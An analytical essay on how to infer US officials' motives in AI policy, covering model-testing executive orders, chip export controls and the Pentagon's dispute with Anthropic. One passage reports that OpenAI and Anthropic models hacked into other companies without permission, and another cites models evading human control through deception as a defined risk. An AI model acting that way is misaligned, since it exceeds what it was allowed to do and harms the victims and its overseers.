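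When inferring motive from AI policy, the relevant loss is the one that officials or their government bear. A shutdown may cost a lab millions of dollars while the officials who ordered it lose almost nothing. If officials stop their own agencies from using a valuable model, the government loses something too. That suggests that they care strongly about some aim, but the aim could still be to punish the company.

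The best private evidence usually comes from documents that officials wrote before a decision, when they had less reason to defend it. Anonymous accounts given to reporters may be just as self-serving as public statements. Testimony is often unavailable because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Arlington Heights case, legal privilege often prevents officials from testifying about their motives. When private and public accounts conflict, the stated reason becomes less credible, but the real one may still be unclear. In the census case, for example, the trial judge concluded that Ross had acted for reasons that remained unknown.

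### Weighing the clues

The four process-tracing tests draw informally on Bayesian reasoning, as Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, explains. This is a way of updating beliefs with probabilities. For two competing explanations, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one explanation is compared with the other before a new clue, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the clue if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is true.

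Suppose the government restricts one lab's model, and the only two possible motives are retaliation and security. A reader initially thinks security is four times as likely, so the odds of retaliation are 1:4, a probability of 20%. These numbers are illustrative.

| Clue | Chance if retaliation | Chance if security | Likelihood ratio | New odds of retaliation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
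| The lab refused a government request a week earlier | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3:4 | 43% |
| The government spared a rival with an equally capable model | 80% | 40% | 2 | 3:2 | 60% |
| Officials lifted the restriction once the lab fixed a security flaw | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | 3:8 | 27% |

The first two clues make retaliation the more likely explanation, but the third reverses that. A reader who began with even odds would end at 3:2, or 60%, after seeing the same evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, acknowledge that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they find the method useful for finding where people disagree. Here, the two readers agree about every clue and disagree only about how likely retaliation was at the start.

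Finding a smoking gun, such as an incriminating memo, changes the odds of retaliation much more than failing to find one. Suppose such a memo would come to light in 20% of cases of retaliation and 1% of other cases. Finding one multiplies the odds of retaliation by 20, while failing to find one multiplies them by 80/99, or about 0.8.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each clue provides separate information. Suppose three newspapers then report that an official called the lab disloyal, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Treating the reports as independent multiplies the odds of retaliation by 27, from 3:8 to 81:8, and raises the probability from 27% to 91%. If all three relied on the same anonymous source, they should count as one report, which would bring the odds to 9:8 and the probability to 53%.

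The clues in the table may overlap too. A lab that has just launched a powerful model is more likely both to be negotiating with the government and to face scrutiny before its rivals. The launch could therefore explain both the lab's refusal and the government's decision to spare a rival, without any retaliation. Suppose this raises the probability of the second clue, if security is the true explanation, from 40% to 60%. The likelihood ratio for that clue then falls from 2 to 4/3, and the probability of retaliation after all three clues is 20%, the same as before considering any of them.

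### When several motives operate at once

In that example, the motive had to be either retaliation or security, not both. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare". According to *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), if two causes work independently, evidence for one does not test the other. For example, an official's angry message about a lab does not show that the security flaw in the lab's model was imaginary.

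A decision is overdetermined if two motives were present and either would have been enough. Suppose officials would have restricted a model because of China alone, and also because of safety alone. Neither motive passes the but-for test, because the restriction would have happened without it, but that doesn't mean neither mattered. In practice, neither better relations with China nor a safer model would have prevented the restriction on its own.

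In other cases, no motive is enough by itself. A restriction might need the support of three agencies, one worried about attacks on banks, another worried about China, and a third that wants to discipline the company. The restriction would fail if any of them objected, so all three motives make a difference, and the government may have no main motive. The U.S. Supreme Court has quoted an earlier ruling that removing even a "subordinate" purpose might have changed legislators' overall judgement of a law. It is often easier to find out whose agreement was necessary and why each of them gave it.

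Motives can also conflict. Fear of misuse might lead officials to restrict a model, while fear of falling behind China leads them to keep the restriction short. The narrowing of Trump's June 2026 order is one example. Officials may therefore have different reasons for starting an action, choosing its scope and ending it. Evidence that concern about China limited a restriction does not show that this concern caused it.

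## Federal testing of new models: repealed in 2025, revived in 2026

President Trump ended a federal system for checking powerful AI models on his first day back in office, and he created a weaker one less than 17 months later. Officials said the repeal was needed for American leadership in AI, and they justified the new order mainly by the danger of cyberattacks. China comes up in the arguments for both decisions, but rarely in the texts themselves.

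### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples of what such a model might do:

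- make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evade human control through deception.

A model with these abilities qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, according to LegisTrack, a website that summarises federal policy. The reports would cover how a company trained its models and who owned the weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run a model. They would also include the results of red-team tests, in which testers act like attackers to find flaws. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, as the law firm Covington (2023) explains.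 Labs had to disclose their test results but did not need permission to release a model.

Biden presented the order as a response to AI's "promise and peril". The dangers he listed included fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security, and most of them would exist without a foreign rival. The order contained some security measures, such as requirements for cloud companies that rent computing power to foreign customers. But in its guiding principles, Biden also promised to work on AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors".

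The same administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the institute's model testing to similar institutes in Europe. Under the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST would receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier labs.

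### From safety to dominance

Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, in a document that also cancelled many of Biden's other policies. According to CIO Dive, he considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Three days later he signed a second order, making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to identify anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, to suspend, revise or cancel it, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

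This second order does not mention China. "Dominance" implies rivals, but the opening paragraph of the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a complaint about American politics. Trump might well have repealed the testing rule even without Chinese competition, since he undid much of Biden's programme the same day. Sacks pointed to DeepSeek in defence of the repeal only after Trump had made the decision.

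When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he presented the change as a shift from regulation to innovation, and told the centre to assess foreign rivals' AI systems as well as American ones. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued.

The action plan, "Winning the Race", followed in July and was much more explicit about China. It directed CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions, and it called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. But it also directed CAISI to work with American labs to test their most powerful models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration therefore did not abandon testing in 2025, but it abolished the labs' duty to report and narrowed the government's interest, which had covered a wide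 range of harms, to national security.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that American companies were in a race with "adversaries" and could not win it under 50 different sets of rules. The administration's stated aims were national and economic security, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The administration does not seem to have treated every state law as a threat to those aims, since Semafor reported that by May 2026 the White House had given OpenAI a green light to seek regulation at the state level.

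### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would limit the release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also combine several flaws into one sophisticated attack, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic gave access to the government and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to selected companies whose software supports banks and other critical systems.

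Biden's order had named this ability, the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, two and a half years earlier. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, later complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The comparison is fair for reporting requirements, but Biden's rule would not have stopped a company from releasing such a model.

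Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave his warning to Wall Street at an urgent meeting he called with Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. Government agencies and companies rushed to get access to Mythos. OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as good at hacking, according to tests by the company and Britain's AI Security Institute. By mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was suggesting a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

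The government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that the White House cited national security to stop Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but did not examine the growth of OpenAI's access programme as closely. Officials concerned only with what the models could do would have had reason to watch both programmes about equally. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, so retaliation could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had been the first to announce such a model and had warned that it was too dangerous to release widely. By 2 June, Anthropic had added another 150 organisations to its programme.

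Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or know as much about advanced hacking as some people in the security services.

### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

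Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the AI executive order. He said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he thought the order would get in the way of "that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) took these quotations from an official press report of the event.

Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with the president. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gives the most detailed account of his role. He had taken part in a review of the order that week, and White House officials believed he was generally happy with it. On Wednesday night he began to raise objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", one senior official said.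 Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews before release would slow innovation and harm the United States in its race with China. He also feared that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory.

Sacks was probably not alone. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Musk denied killing the order.

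Other explanations have nothing to do with China. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, wanted the order. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all planned to send junior executives to the ceremony instead of their chief executives. That might explain moving the ceremony, but not why Trump criticised the order's contents or why his staff then changed them.

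### What changed in 12 days

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, worked to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump approved a revised version on the night of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next day without a ceremony. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, he felt that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review.

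Gizmodo published the full text of the May draft, so it is possible to compare it with the signed order in the Federal Register.

| Provision | Draft for 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by labs | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out in the same words |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
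| Measure of a model's cyber abilities | Classified benchmarks | Classified benchmarks |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce's role | Lead agencies consult the director of NIST | Lead agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

A lab can decline to share a model, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's work on setting the threshold (Breaking Defense, 2026). The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as banks or power companies, which the developer and the government choose together. The public might get it even later. According to Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026), the draft left open what would happen if a model failed the government's tests. The signed order also leaves this open.

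Some accounts overstate the changes. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had secured the shorter window and a voluntary framework limited to advanced models. Sacks and an official at the National Economic Council had also reportedly pushed for the wording against licensing. But the May draft already included all of this except the shorter window. Sacks may have won the other terms in earlier negotiations, but they cannot have changed Trump's mind between 21 May and 2 June.

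Observers therefore disagree about who won. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), published by the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The CSIS analysis concludes that opponents of regulation still dominate, because even the draft was voluntary and the final version was weaker. Both views are consistent with the text, since Cooksey compares the order with the draft, while CSIS compares it with the licensing system that Hassett had floated.

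### Did a US model start the pressure and fear of China limit it?

The evidence for the first half of this explanation is strong. The administration showed little interest in new duties for labs until Anthropic announced Mythos, and then produced a draft order within weeks. The order also focuses on the cyber abilities that had alarmed officials. Those abilities determine which models qualify, and Treasury helps lead a new clearinghouse where companies and agencies can find and repair software flaws. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) likewise justified the order by citing models' ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities with little human help. Neither WIRED nor CSIS traces the order to a Chinese model. Bessent would have had to worry about criminals using a tool like Mythos to break into banks even if China had no AI industry.

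Trump's public explanation matches what Sacks reportedly told him in private, so it is less likely that Trump came up with competition with China as an excuse afterwards. Senior officials speaking anonymously to Politico also described a group in the White House that wanted lighter regulation to help the industry compete with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026).

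But this limit was small. The draft was already voluntary before Sacks called, and the visible effects of his intervention were a 12-day delay and a window shortened by 60 days. Those 60 days could matter if the American lead is only a few months. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day wait is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race. However, the wait would delay only a model's release. The lab could still use the model itself and train the next one, so the American research lead could shrink by much less than 90 days.

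Industry lobbying explains the size of the change at least as well. Companies had asked for a 14-day window, and 30 days looks like a compromise between that and the original 90. The dispute ended when Trump believed the industry would accept the new terms, and there is no report that anyone reassessed the threat from China in the meantime. A company that must delay a product for three months loses sales whether its competitors are Chinese or American. Sacks's worry that a later president might make the system compulsory would apply even without a foreign rival.

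The industry was divided, though. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had prompted the order, both supported a voluntary review. Musk and Zuckerberg, who reportedly opposed it, own competing labs. Semafor reports that officials at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff who wanted faster AI development were receptive to the objections. These officials may have believed that regulation would help China, and the lobbyists may have used that argument because they knew the officials believed it. The evidence best supports the view that the order was limited to avoid slowing American companies. Competition with China was one reason for this, but Trump's dislike of regulation and the companies' own interests might have been enough without it.

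Many Republicans, however, wanted the government to test models. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other supporters of the president had signed a letter that week asking him to require tests before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. With the midterm elections five months away, a voluntary order let Trump respond to these voters without imposing anything on the labs. Electoral politics could help explain why he signed an order he disliked, but Bessent had become alarmed before the letter or the poll appeared.

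### Was the order already aimed at China?

Another reading is that the order targeted China from the beginning, and that China was also a reason to keep it short. The statement of purpose refers to theft by "adversaries" and to "global AI dominance". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the NSA director's role gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Early access might also give the NSA a head start in using the models against foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service interprets the order as covering defensive and offensive cyber operations.

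National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days later, supports this reading more directly. It directs the security services to work with companies to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to improve the security of data centers. These measures mobilise AI for national security, and China is an obvious target.

Other parts of the order fit a more general concern about security. Its practical measures would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend themselves, and its section on prosecuting hackers applies to anyone. No provision treats Chinese users or companies differently from anyone else. The NSA's involvement would also make sense even if officials were thinking mainly about criminals. Cai and colleagues report that industry officials had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews,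 and the NSA has expertise in hacking that CAISI may lack.

According to WIRED, Bessent could begin exploring talks with China about a similar cross-border framework once Trump had signed the order. He had put those talks on hold while the administration settled its domestic policy. The plan suggests that at least one official behind the order saw powerful hacking models as a danger to both countries. It does not rule out a motive aimed at China, since rivals often negotiate about weapons that they also point at each other.

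### How voluntary the system became

The White House soon pressed companies to take part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June it publicly called on Meta to submit its models. OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and later that month Google said it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

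Officials discussed the detailed framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). They finished it that month, and it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups demanded that it be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not.

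The secrecy makes it harder to judge the government's motives. Published benchmarks might show whether the NSA was looking for abilities that would help a criminal gang or ones useful mainly to a foreign intelligence service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that independent research centres with security clearance assess the models first.

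Incidents in the first summer also exposed a gap in Trump's order, under which the NSA measures how well a model can hack but not whether it will do so without permission. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models. Biden's definition had included models that could evade human control.

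The promise not to create a licensing system only prevents agencies from using the order's section on frontier models to justify one. A later clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the export controls that Commerce soon used against Anthropic.

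## Chip export controls as a test of how far China drives policy

Commerce had been restricting chip exports for more than three years before it applied export controls to Anthropic's models, and the chip controls were openly aimed mainly at China. They are a useful benchmark because, if officials compromised on keeping chips from China, there is less reason to assume that China alone explains how they treat American labs.

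### How the controls define an advanced chip

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of weights until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, and an advanced chip can do thousands of them at once. Labs link thousands of chips, so the speed of each chip's memory and the connections between chips also matter. A lab with slower chips can use more of them, but it needs more electricity and loses more time moving data.

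BIS released its first major rule on 7 October 2022. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes the rule as an attempt to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

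BIS now calls the score total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Nvidia responded to the rule by selling Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. BIS closed that loophole in October 2023 and said it was restricting chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fast memory but a low enough TPP to stay outside the new limits.

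| Chip or limit | Approximate TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Threshold of October 2022 | 4,800 | Licence needed at or above this level if connections were also fast |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Trump approved sales in December 2025 |
| Ceiling of January 2026 | 21,000 | BIS considers applications below this level case by case |
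| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Trump has declined to allow sales |

### From denial to licensed sales

On 15 January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with better terms for countries that accepted safety and security conditions. The rule also placed the weights of certain AI models under export control. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced it would not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of these reasons implies that officials had become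 less worried about China.

In April 2025, the administration tightened the controls by requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia told investors that the government feared the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July, officials agreed to allow the sales. Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August, the administration suggested that the government take 15% of the revenue, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

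Trump went further on 8 December 2025. After weeks of discussion with his advisers, he let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). In his announcement, reposted in TrumpDailyPosts' *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (2025), he gave mostly economic reasons, saying the policy would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He complained that Biden had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. He also promised to protect national security and keep the American lead in AI.

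BIS wrote the decision into its rules on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would now consider each application individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP ceiling is more than four times the 2022 threshold. The seller must certify, among other things, that:

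- sales to China will not delay any American orders
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to customers in the United States
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export
- the buyer will screen remote users.

Officially, the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Limiting sales to China to half of American sales fits a policy of staying ahead of China while selling to it, but not one of denying it advanced chips altogether.

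So far the sales have been small. The government granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia said they had not generated much interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China could avoid export controls by "simply renting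 what they can't buy" (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much stronger rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It regulates the supply of chips to the data center rather than the rental itself. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data center can be in any foreign country.

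The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200 chips, far fewer than the millions that Amodei thinks the most powerful AI will require. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips between them. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case and has not said that it will normally refuse.

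The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters meet certain reporting requirements. The rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

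BIS states that the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of the companies concerned to train advanced models. It warns that such models could support weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. These security reasons apply to every embargoed country, but China is the only one with several companies close to the leading American labs, so in practice this is mainly a policy of denying China the means to train such models.

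The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This suggests that Commerce was not the main force behind the rule.

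The timing also suggests a political motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before BIS issued the rule, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Four days before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer criticism. But a "long-awaited" rule of 132 pages was probably in preparation before Huang resigned, so the scandal explains the rule's timing better than the decision to write it.

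### Why sell advanced chips to China?

If the government's overriding aim were to deny AI to China, relaxing chip controls would undermine that aim the most. Amodei argues that a shortage of chips is what could keep China from building the most powerful AI. Yet eight months after restricting the H20, Trump approved exports of a chip with more than six times its processing performance.

The officials' main answer is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. According to Profit's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), they believed that selling China no chips would help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and saw the H200 decision as a compromise between that and selling Nvidia's best chips. Sacks also thinks that keeping China dependent is how to win the race. If officials believe this, the sales are evidence that denying China chips was not their overriding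 aim, but not that they had stopped competing with China.

But the dependence argument only works if Beijing allows its companies to become dependent. Chinese authorities had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, and TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025) noted that the authorities might hamper H200 sales too. The low sales since then suggest that the policy has done little to keep Chinese developers on American chips. If those developers bought many H200s, they could train better models while Huawei continued to improve its own chips. The surcharge also fits the argument poorly, because it makes American chips either more expensive for the buyer or less profitable for the seller.

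Officials also have reason to use export controls as bargaining chips. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, which affected many Chinese firms. After Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce, BIS suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Lutnick's comment about magnets suggests that the H20 was part of similar bargaining. Critics object to using the controls this way. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies "flow overseas" and that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Both statements came six weeks before the midterm elections, but the bills Schumer was promoting also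 had Republican sponsors.

Revenue is the third reason, and Trump stated it openly. The surcharge is good evidence that money mattered. If the H200 is harmless, there is no security reason to charge for exporting it, and if it is dangerous, a surcharge does not reduce its military value. The government has probably earned little because sales have been low, but what officials hoped to gain in December 2025 is better evidence of their motives than what Nvidia later sold.

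The government still wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Trump has kept Blackwell chips out of any deal, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent them elsewhere. But the H200 sales show that he was willing to let China have some advanced chips in exchange for other benefits. Different parts of the government may also rank these aims differently, since Trump personally announced the sales, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

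### Chip sellers and AI labs

The government licensed H200 sales to China in May 2026. In June it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including a British or Canadian customer, could use two of its models. Concern about China alone does not easily explain why the second measure was so much broader. The difference makes more sense if officials were worried about immediate misuse, because a model that is good at hacking can do harm as soon as someone gains access to it, while a chip is only one input. Officials were also stricter with the newest products in both cases, since they did not allow Blackwell sales to China. However, they let allies buy Blackwell chips, and the June controls made no exception for allies.

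Chip sellers have also had clearer rules than AI labs. BIS restricted the H20 by private letter, the same tool it later used against Anthropic, but most of its chip controls are public, have numerical thresholds and apply to every seller. The Diffusion Rule would have created a public control on the weights of certain models. BIS never enforced it, and formally removed that category from its regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. By then BIS had already restricted one company's models.

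Nvidia had much better access to the president than Anthropic did. Roll Call reports that Trump cultivated a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Gain AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but in 2025 the White House backed an Nvidia-led campaign that removed it from the annual defence bill. Anthropic wants tighter controls. In July 2026 its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said Chinese labs were copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in weakening these competitors. But if the administration's first priority had been to deny China advanced chips, Anthropic would have been a natural ally. Instead, it received the harshest treatment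 of any American lab despite supporting chip controls.

Other labs took the opposite side in the chip debate. In September 2026 a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking on advanced chips, out of the defence bill. The group argued that even the impression of deeper US government control over American technology would be harmful.

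By 9 December 2026 the House had nevertheless included that measure and two others in its final version of the defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

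Since Trump already refuses to allow Blackwell sales, the AI Overwatch Act would initially change little for Nvidia. It would mainly stop him from offering the chips to China in a trade deal. If Congress passes the bill in December 2026, the ban will last until at least June 2028, when Trump will still be in office.

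## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. When the company refused, the administration blacklisted it. The lab, not the government, invoked safety in this dispute. Two federal courts have since examined officials' emails and memos and reached opposite conclusions about the officials' motives.

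### The two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, and the company won its Pentagon contract in July 2025.

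By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a weapon by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

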